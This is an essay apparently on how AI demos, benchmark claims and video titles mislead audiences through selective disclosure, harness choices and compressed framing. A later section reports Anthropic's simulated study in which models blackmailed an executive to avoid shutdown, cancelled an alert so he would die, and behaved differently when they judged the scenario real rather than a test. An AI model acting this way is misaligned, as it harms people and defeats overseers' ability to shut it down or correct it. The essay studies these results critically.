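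The theorem needs conditions that short AI content rarely meets. The buyer has to know that the data exist. If viewers knew that a maker had run ten attempts and would post any success, they would take her silence as strong evidence that the system was unreliable, since a reliable system fails ten times in a row only once in ten billion. In practice, viewers don't notice when a company leaves a clip unposted. Milgrom acknowledges that his assumption is extreme, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

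He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, much like someone watching a thirty-second clip. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows as many of his most favourable results as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This helps when results come as scores. If the best of ten essays got 70 out of 100, the other nine got 70 or less. It doesn't help when the system either succeeds or fails, because "no better than a success" describes every possible result. The viewer of the travel clip is therefore back at 53%, and even that requires knowing that there were ten attempts.

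Real people are also less sceptical than Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of this game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. Someone scrolling past a clip seldom gets such feedback, since he is unlikely to find out later that the system usually failed.

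Milgrom returned to the subject in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), a survey for general economists. He asks the reader to imagine investing in a company whose officers present an audited financial statement and "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". The two look equally solid in a presentation, although an auditor has checked the accounts and probably nobody has counted how many times the company rehearsed the demonstration.

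### Persuading a perfect reasoner

The problems described so far come from things the audience can't see. But a company that published every result could still steer people by choosing which test to run.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to get each case right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses and forensic tests to use, but he must report whatever he finds. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

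The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a deliberately imprecise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts. (If she needs slightly more than 50%, he can arrange to incriminate 29 innocent people instead.) She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent, even though nobody has lied to her and her reasoning is correct.

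The prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases. However he designs the investigation, a rational judge's beliefs must average the 30% she started with. If he leaves her at 50% in some cases and at zero in the rest, at most 60% of cases can be at 50%, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. For an audience that starts below the level of belief at which it acts, the highest rate of persuasion is its starting belief divided by that level.

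A company can do the same thing with an AI product. Suppose potential customers think it 30% likely that a system can handle legal paperwork, and will buy it if that estimate reaches 50%. The company announces a test that every capable system passes, along with three in seven of the incapable ones, and promises to publish the result. A pass raises the customers' estimate to 50%, so even customers who fully understand how the test works will buy 60% of the time. The test can't be so easy that every system passes, because a pass would then give customers no information.

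By their own standards, the customers gain nothing from the test. Without it, they would decline every time and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, they correctly decline 40 incapable systems and correctly buy 30 capable ones, so they are still right in 70 cases. The company takes the whole benefit of the information. Customers could protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence. If they refused to pay until they were 75% confident, the company could persuade them only 40% of the time, and even that would require a more accurate test.

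This case is hard to fit to the definitions of manipulation, since the audience has true information, can reflect on it and knows who chose it. But the company picked the test for its effect on what customers would do rather than on what they would learn. That is close to the indifference Klenk objects to, though some will call it merely shrewd selling.

The model assumes that the sender commits to a test in public and can't distort or hide the result, which most makers of clips never do. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention some settings that come close, such as clinical trials, which the major medical journals won't consider unless the researchers registered them before enrolling anyone, and free trial versions of software, where customers see the results for themselves. They also show that a sender without this commitment can't do better than one with it, so the 60% is an upper limit.

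*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who makes one public commitment but can also run extra experiments in private and show only the ones he likes. The paper's example is the drug industry, where companies register some trials in advance and run others after approval. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the secrecy doesn't matter, because the sender can prove he is hiding nothing by running uninformative experiments until he reaches that maximum and then disclosing them all.

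Problems arise when the audience doesn't know how many tests the company could have run. Suppose a customer can ignore a product, try it for a month or sign a long contract, and a public test has persuaded him to try it. The company now has a reason to run more tests in private and publish any result that might get him to sign. He knows this, so he trusts its published results less. If he is uncertain enough about how many more tests it can run, the company can't persuade him as often as it could if it were able to commit itself in advance. The prosecutor doesn't have this problem, because a judge who already convicts can't be persuaded to do anything more. AI companies can rerun a test far more cheaply than drug companies can, and outsiders have little idea how often they do it. A company with a good product therefore has a selfish reason to publish its attempts.

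### An edited demonstration

In December 2023, Google presented Gemini, then its new family of AI models, in a six-minute video. A person drew a duck, moved objects around and made hand gestures, while a voice commented as if it were watching through a camera. Google noted in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. But it confirmed to Bloomberg that the people who made the video had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, rather than talking to a system that watched them.

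The difference is clearest in a game of rock, paper, scissors. In the video, the voice recognises the game from the player's moving hand. According to Google's blog post about the prompts, the model got pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that this was a game. Recognising the game from three stills and a hint is respectable, but it is much weaker evidence that Gemini could follow events as they happened.

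Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the team made the video to illustrate what people might build with Gemini and to inspire developers. That would have been a fair purpose for a clearly labeled concept film. But many viewers took the video for a recording of a working product, and few were likely to look for the hint in a developer blog. Companies later released assistants that can talk about live video, but the demonstration was not evidence that Google had one in 2023.

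### Two true scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 that day. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another.

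The set-ups differ in their harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of losing the older parts. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both:

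| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% near the top and explains the harness in a footnote. According to another note, scores are the maximum at any effort level, so 99.9% is also the best of six scores. The choice of harness matters a great deal here, but taking the best of six matters little because all six adapter scores are above 96%.

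OpenAI had argued for its choice in July, before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the test's public games with the standard harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's products don't do this, so the company considers the higher score closer to what customers get.

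That argument is reasonable, and ARC Prize partly accepts it. It treats the harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter tests how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. The 99.9% figure may matter more to someone deciding whether to use Astra, but 62.7% is the relevant figure for judging how far ahead of its rivals it is.

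OpenAI's table is misleading because it mixes results from different harnesses. It puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which both come from the standard harness. The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% then spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology site had also published it without the caveat. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. An honest clip could have reported that eightfold improvement and still impressed almost anyone.

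With the Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the games' levels, which OpenAI's post presents as roughly matching people. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but declines to call Astra artificial general intelligence. It defines that as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life.

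Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five of the other launch figures after publication, TNW reports. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back across the versions that Fortune compared. Two researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. This resembles the travel-booking maker's ten attempts, except that the company varies the conditions instead of relying on luck. A more innocent explanation comes from Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI, who said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should state what changed when they revise a score. Not all the edits favoured Astra, though TNW thinks most of them did.

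### A frightening number from a chatbot

People who warn about AI select evidence too. One video's central claim was that AI had a 70% risk of killing us all, a figure it attributed to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading chatbots at the time. A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about this danger, objected that the makers seemed to have chosen their prompts to get scary answers. In one exchange, the user had asked the chatbot to restate its answer in a more "entertaining" and "blunt" way.

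A chatbot will answer the same question repeatedly, in any wording, at almost no cost, so in terms of the travel example, the number of attempts is practically unlimited. Someone who wants an alarming percentage can get one whether AI is extremely dangerous or fairly safe, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. Even the answer to a single neutral prompt would be weak evidence, because a chatbot's estimate draws on what people have written about the risk, not on inside knowledge. Claude's answers to Bernie Sanders had the same weakness.

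The video did disclose that a newer version had given a lower risk of 40% to 50%. It then added that the chatbot had put the chance of survival at only 30% to 40% when asked to be completely honest, blunt and realistic. The request for bluntness is at least as likely to explain this second answer, but a viewer might take the answer as a truth the chatbot had been withholding.

The critic's other example is closer to ordinary cherry-picking. The video cited Anthropic's finding that deception by an AI model can go undetected, but left out the company's follow-up work, in which researchers caught such models using fairly simple measurements of their internal activity. Researchers had deliberately trained those models to misbehave, so the follow-up doesn't settle whether the method would catch a model that had learned to deceive by itself. But someone who hears only the first result will think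 that researchers have no promising way to detect deception.

The critic complained out of fairness, because the forum had only praised this video but would have been hostile to one that misled people towards the opposite conclusion. The critic also conceded that outreach has to trade some accuracy for entertainment. That might justify being blunt and brief, but not choosing prompts to raise the number, since the number was what viewers were supposed to learn.

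### Choosing the experts

A film-maker who interviews experts selects evidence in much the same way. *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, follows Roher, a father-to-be, as he tries to understand the dangers and promise of AI. Any film like this invites dispute about who gets to speak and whose interviews are placed side by side.

Suppose 90 of every 100 experts hold one view and ten hold another. A film that interviews one from each group can quote both accurately and still leave its audience thinking the field is evenly divided. If the ten are the best talkers, the audience may even think most experts agree with them. A film that features only the most frightened and the most enthusiastic people leaves out anyone who thinks both groups exaggerate, or who cares more about AI's current effects on jobs and privacy.

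A film-maker can fairly reply that interviews aren't a poll. A minority may be right, and viewers learn more from a strong version of each argument than from nine people saying the same thing. Courts rely on a similar theory, that if each side has a motive to present its own evidence, the judge will hear all of it. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but that reality often has more than two sides. The future of AI certainly has more than two. Pairing experts is therefore a good way to present the arguments, but a film could better show how many people believe them by putting a survey result on the screen.

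### What disclosure costs in a short clip

The easiest remedy is to state the number of attempts. OpenAI's launch post does this for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Without the words "within four attempts", a reader could mistake 99.2% for the chance that Astra solves a task on its first try.

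Giving both figures is better still, because readers can't calculate one from the other. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the same tasks in one attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%. They solved 68.7%, so Sol must fail repeatedly at some tasks. The travel clip's calculation also assumed independent attempts. When failures are concentrated in certain tasks, extra attempts give a maker fewer lucky successes on hard tasks, but she can avoid this by choosing an easy task.

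An attempt count is also easy to fudge. A maker who rewrites her prompt thirty times and then films ten runs could say "ten attempts" and believe she was being honest. She could avoid the problem by deciding in advance which attempt she will post, which takes up no screen time and restores the clip's full likelihood ratio of 4.5. But she then has to post whatever happens. If the system is unreliable, that will be a failure four times out of five, and few people will share it. Viewers also have to take her word for it, since anyone can type "first try". A live demonstration is more convincing, but it takes longer and can fail publicly.

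Publishing the prompts takes almost no screen time either, because they can go in a link or a pinned comment. Hardly any viewers will read them, but a few critics will, and they can tell the others. The complaint about the 70% video depended on a record of what the user had typed, whereas Aron Peterson could only guess at what Ruairi Robinson had given Seedance. Some makers have good reasons to keep a prompt private, for instance if it would help people misuse the system, and companies may not want competitors to copy their methods. They could still say in the caption that the system received a hint, pictures or human help.

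Showing failures beside successes takes the most time. One failure could fill half of a fifteen-second clip, and the maker has to decide which failure to show. An absurd one might get more views than the success and leave people with too low an opinion of the system. Even a typical one can mislead. In the travel example, a failure is eight times as likely from an unreliable system as from a reliable one, so a viewer who assumed that one success and one failure were two random attempts would be only 36% confident that the system was reliable, which is far too low if it had succeeded nine times out of ten.

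A caption that reads "worked 9 times out of 10" avoids this and takes about two seconds to read. If the caption is true and covers every attempt, the result it reports is roughly 95,000 times as probable from the reliable system as from the unreliable one, compared with 4.5 times for the single success. For a video generator, the maker could also play all ten results at once in a grid, though each would be too small to judge in detail.

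These disclosures are of little use unless they stay with the clip. OpenAI says in a footnote to its launch post that the demonstration clips are "edited excerpts", but the footnote isn't included when someone reposts a clip. Words inside the frame are harder to separate from it. Written posts can also include the conditions behind a result. Simon Willison, who writes a widely read software blog, gave both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, the cost of each and the difference between the harnesses in a couple of sentences. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports both results in its twelve-word headline.

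## Fitting a result into a minute and a title

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons. People on X spent the weekend arguing about whether AI was "taking off", according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* in Faster, Please!. A short title for the news might have read "AI can now do 16-hour jobs". The trouble with that title comes from shortening the result, not from picking out a lucky one, because METR tests each model on a whole set of tasks.

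### Where the 16 hours come from

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a collection of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the average time of the people who succeeded. (METR uses the geometric mean, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average.)

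The AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's odds of success to t, the time the task takes a human. The odds are (h ÷ t)^k, where k sets how quickly they fall as tasks get longer and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the odds are even.

For Mythos Preview, METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and an 80% horizon of about three hours. (The writer Ramez Naam gives four hours for the second figure: Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is making a larger argument about what such numbers mean.)

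If we take 16 hours and three hours as exact, k is about 0.83, and the model should succeed at about 64% of eight-hour tasks and 91% of one-hour tasks. It should reach 95% at about 27 minutes and 99% at just under four minutes. These last two figures are only illustrations, since METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability. But someone who needs work to be right 95% of the time could fairly summarize the same results as "AI can now do half-hour jobs".

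| Words in the title | What METR reported |
|---|---|
| "AI" | One model, Claude Mythos Preview |
| "can now do" | Success about half the time, or 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours |
| "16-hour" | At least 16 hours of a skilled human's time, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 |
| "jobs" | Self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can mark |

AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so readers of the title may also wrongly imagine a model working alone for 16 hours. "Half the time" is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

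"Jobs" is probably the most misleading word. METR bases task lengths on how long a new hire or freelancer would need without knowing the project. According to Naam, someone who already knows it might be up to ten times faster, so a 16-hour task could take them less than two hours. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences between the tasks and real jobs that METR acknowledges. For example, the tasks don't involve working with anyone else, and mistakes have consequences in few of them.

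Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, also objected to the May posts in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He called a 50% success rate a low bar and pointed out that success at software tasks doesn't mean a model could watch a new film and discuss its plot sensibly. He was right about what the number covers. But METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard gives shorter times without making progress look much slower.

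### The number that fits is the weakest one

The 16-hour figure is less certain than almost any of METR's other measurements. A model with a 16-hour horizon solves most of METR's tasks, so few are hard enough to show the limit of its ability. METR warns on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) introduced the current set of tasks in January, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

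Readers can easily miss this uncertainty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours. Visitors to METR's website could see an interval from 5 to 66 hours by moving a cursor over the model's dot, but people who saw a screenshot on X could not. David Rein of METR wrote in a separate post that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

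METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so not all the errors overstate AI's abilities. METR may also have given harder tasks to better people, a possible bias that remains untested and could affect the doubling time too.

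METR gives different models the same kinds of tasks, and newer models keep solving longer ones. That is informative even if nobody knows exactly how the tasks compare with office work, and it is a good answer to Witkin, who thinks the chart conveys almost nothing of substance.

But a trend is hard to put in a title, and it also has conditions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. The reported rate depends largely on which years are measured. Over two years, doubling every seven months produces about elevenfold growth, while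 doubling every four months produces 64-fold growth.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart.

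Researchers can drop such details before anyone else repeats the result, though critics sometimes blame social media for the loss. In 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care in METR's technical paper but complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped its qualifications and, as Marcus put it in *The latest AI scaling graph*, claimed far more than the study supported. Someone who repeats a researcher's own tweet has reason to think it's safe to do so.

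### A version in 40 words

Most of what the title leaves out would fit in a short clip:

> METR tested Claude Mythos Preview on software tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans about 16 hours (plausibly 8.5 to 55), and 80% of the time on tasks that take them three hours.

That takes about 16 seconds to say. It leaves out that the true figure could lie beyond what METR can measure, that the human times are for people new to the project, and that many of those times are estimates. A maker with another ten seconds should probably add the first of these. The interval is worth including because it discourages people from treating 16 hours as exact.

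The maker still needs a title, and 40 words won't fit. "AI now finishes some 16-hour coding tasks" is only one word longer than the original. It leaves out how often the model succeeds, but "some" stops readers from assuming that it always does, and "coding tasks" stops them from thinking of their own jobs. A title can't include everything, but it can avoid suggesting things that the maker has to correct in the rest of the clip.

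The title of METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), did this rather well. The update, published in November, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. A clip showing only those two results would give viewers far too low an opinion of the models, which kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers.

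OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but the agents still failed at more than half of the shorter tasks. A short clip could accurately report either the increase or the failures alone, and viewers would get very different impressions of what the agents can do depending on which clip they saw.

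Naam is sceptical. From such data, he calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figures in AI's favour. Different units may explain some of the gap, since work that takes OpenAI's own researchers an hour could take METR's outsiders much longer. Naam believes the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. His title calls the charts "wrong", but in the article he allows that they may be "narrowly correct" about the benchmark. Most people who see only the title will conclude that METR made a mistake, when his main complaint is about what other people infer from its work.

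### A laboratory result about blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is harder to shorten than METR's figure, because its results depend almost entirely on a situation the researchers invented. They set up a fictional company and let AI models read its email and send messages without approval. In the best-known version, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model tried to blackmail him.

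Researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, according to the Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?"; Huxiu, 2026).

Anthropic also cautioned that its researchers had never seen such behaviour in real use. They had deliberately closed off nearly every acceptable way for the model to protect itself or its goals, and they thought such an extreme situation unlikely outside the laboratory. When a model had a legitimate option, it usually took it. When the researchers removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, the blackmail rate was zero.

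The 96% rate applies only once a model is in this situation. The rate of blackmail in practice would be 96% multiplied by how often the situation arises. If it arose once in a million conversations, there would be roughly one blackmail attempt per million conversations. Nobody knows the real frequency, and it could rise as companies give AI systems more access and freedom. A viewer who hears only "AI models blackmail people 96% of the time" won't know to ask how often the situation arises.

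The experiment was still worth doing. Car makers crash cars on purpose to learn what happens in a collision, even though most journeys don't involve one. Anthropic wanted to know what models might do under pressure before anyone relied on them in such situations. Several companies' models behaved in similar ways, which is some evidence that the problem wasn't limited to Anthropic's models.

The models may also have recognised the story as a test and played along. Anthropic tried to check by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and under 7% of runs where it said it was being tested. A model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour, but this result makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting.

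A few words can convey a result's most important condition. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes "stress tests in simulated corporate environments" in its second sentence, before it mentions any harm. A reader who stops there knows that no real executive received a threat. The title, however, includes the frightening phrase "insider threat" and leaves out the simulation.

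### From "blackmail" to "murder"

A video about Anthropic's study reached a reported ten million views after Drew Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told creators in Berkeley that such material can win huge audiences if they frame it correctly.

The detail he found in Anthropic's paper was presumably its most extreme scenario, in which the executive was trapped in a room and would die unless an alert brought help. The model could cancel that alert. The researchers called this set-up extremely contrived. Most of the models they tested cancelled the alert in at least some runs.

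The word "murder" had some truth to it. Most of us would use it for a person who cancelled an emergency call so that someone would die and be unable to fire him. It can also be fairer to name a study's worst finding than a milder one, just as a newspaper would lead with a factory's fatal safety fault rather than its late deliveries. Viewers who clicked could learn about the experiment, and hardly any of them would otherwise have read Anthropic's paper.

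The first objection to the title is that a viewer can't tell from the word "murder" that the executive didn't exist and nobody died. The researchers found roughly that "AI would murder in a test", whereas "AI tried to murder someone" describes a crime that never took place. The word also makes the study's least realistic scenario represent the whole study. And Spartz chose it to get more views, not because he had reconsidered which finding mattered most.

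If one in 20 people who see a video's title click on it, ten million views mean that another 190 million people saw the title and scrolled past. The real numbers are probably different, since people see the same title more than once and reach videos in other ways. But people who see only the title usually far outnumber those who watch, and they miss any careful explanation five minutes into the video.

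"Murder" was therefore defensible as a description of what some models did in a simulation, but misleading to anyone who learned nothing else about it. Adding "in a simulation" to the title would have removed most of the objection. It might also have reduced Spartz's views, but nobody knows by how much because he didn't test the two titles against each other.

His story is weaker evidence about the effect of a title's wording than it sounds. It concerns one video, and he is the source. He changed the title after the video had failed, rather than showing the two titles to different people at the same time. YouTube might have started recommending the video more widely for some other reason. Or the new title might have done slightly better, leading YouTube to recommend the video more, which brought more views and more recommendations until a small difference in appeal became an enormous difference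 in audience.

### Exaggeration without an exaggerator

A creator can drift towards exaggeration without deciding to. Suppose she writes ten titles for each video and tries to make them all accurate. Some come out a little stronger than the evidence and others a little weaker. She tests them and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. Stronger claims get slightly more clicks, with a correlation of 0.3.

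The best of ten titles will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in clicks. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.46, so the winner is typically about half a standard deviation stronger than her usual title, which nobody would notice. But she writes the next ten titles in the style of the last winner. If they vary as much as before, then after five videos her winning title will be about 2.3 standard deviations stronger than her original average. That is stronger than 99% of the titles she would have written at the start, even though she never chose a title because it was exaggerated.

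Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to get larger cattle. Real creators don't drift so steadily, because some notice and stop, and viewers complain in the comments. Platforms also record how long people watch, so a title that promises something the video doesn't contain may lose viewers within seconds. This protects viewers from disappointment more than from false beliefs. Someone who clicked expecting a murder and heard a gripping account of the trapped executive has no reason to leave, even if he ends up thinking the danger was real.

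The best experimental evidence on titles comes from Upworthy, a website that became famous in the 2010s for headlines people found hard to resist. Its staff wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random, and recorded the clicks. Because the story stayed the same, differences in clicks had to come from how it was presented. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 versions of these stories, which visitors saw more than 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times.

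In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. The click rate was only about 15 per 1,000 showings, so one more negative word would have brought roughly one extra click for every 3,000 showings. That gain would still be worthwhile for a site with millions of visitors.

In the study, words associated with sadness increased clicks, but those associated with fear slightly reduced them, so it doesn't fully support the idea that fear sells. Negative words aren't necessarily exaggerations, since plenty of news is bad, and Upworthy's visitors were reading a website a decade ago rather than scrolling through videos about AI. The study is strong evidence that testing can push headlines in a direction no editor chose, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the word "murder" in Spartz's case.

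After a creator selects what to include in a post, a feed's algorithm selects which posts people see. Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this second selection in February 2023 with about 800 Twitter users. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by how likely people were to respond to them. For each participant, a browser extension collected the posts the algorithm had chosen and the latest posts from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants rated posts from both sets so the researchers could compare them.

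Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. The participants didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. An algorithm that ranks by responses can therefore promote things that people react to but wouldn't choose. A creator who checks her view counts is learning from a system of this kind, although political anger isn't the same as exaggeration about AI, and companies change their algorithms often.

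Audiences select too, and they can do it without misquoting anyone, by repeating only the half of a statement that suits them. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that runaway superintelligence would destroy human civilisation within ten years at over 10%, but he also wrote that the risk from models already in use was manageable. Huxiu observed that people arguing for regulation wanted the number, those who suspected a publicity campaign wanted evidence of one, and hardly anyone repeated the reassurance.

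A maker could still test titles against one another, but include only those she'd be content for people to remember if they never saw the video. The winner would still tend to be the strongest of the set, though she would have limited how strong it could be before she saw any results.

### When a clear explanation makes people too sure

Compression can also make people trust their own judgement more. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Scharrer and colleagues (2017) gave laypeople real articles about scientific findings, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgements of them. The researchers call this the easiness effect, and they worry that people who have understood a simple account forget how much they still depend on experts.

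The METR chart shows how this could happen. It has one line, two axes and a unit everyone knows, so someone can understand it in ten seconds and feel ready to predict when AI will take his job. If he had first learned about the logistic curve, the estimated human times and the interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, he would know much more but might feel less ready. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors and researchers studying the chart for confirmation of what they already believed, so the effect may not be limited to beginners.

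The experiment doesn't mean that clear writing is bad for people. Agreeing with a popular article is fine if the article is right, and confidence is a problem only when it exceeds accuracy. Scharrer and colleagues tested written articles, and a video with music and a likeable presenter might have a larger or smaller effect. Saying in plain language what viewers can't judge from a clip is a better remedy than making the clip harder to understand, because people would stop watching a harder clip and watch something else. For example, a presenter could say, "You can't tell from this chart how long AI will take to do your own work," which is as easy to understand as the chart.

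### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Many makers leave out the interval because they expect it to make them look unsure. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, using facts about subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some participants saw only a number. Others saw the number with a range or a statement that it was uncertain. The researchers then asked how much participants trusted the number and its source. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, with the site's readers as participants.

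Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a range. Words may have lowered trust more because a vague phrase, unlike a range, leaves people to guess how wrong the number might be.

The results of these experiments may not apply to AI clips. Official unemployment figures have narrow ranges, but the top of METR's interval is more than six times the bottom, so a viewer could reasonably wonder why anyone published the number. People may also expect more caution from the BBC than from a YouTuber. And the experiments measured trust, not whether anyone would have clicked, so a creator who gives the range could keep her viewers' trust and still lose their attention to someone who leaves it out.

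For people who are already watching, though, the evidence favours giving the range. Saying "plausibly anywhere from 8.5 to 55" takes about three seconds and is likely to reduce trust in the maker less than a sentence about how noisy the measurement is.

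## Framing the message and appealing to fear

A maker who reports METR's estimate with its full range still has to decide what her clip is about. She could present longer time horizons as a threat to office jobs, a help to medical research or a step towards people losing control of AI. She also has to choose whether to say that the model succeeds half the time or that it fails half the time. Researchers call both choices framing, but the two change opinions differently.

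### Two kinds of framing

Equivalence framing means describing the same fact in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most (72%) chose the certain option. A second group chose between letting 400 people die and taking a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 of the 600 means letting 400 die.

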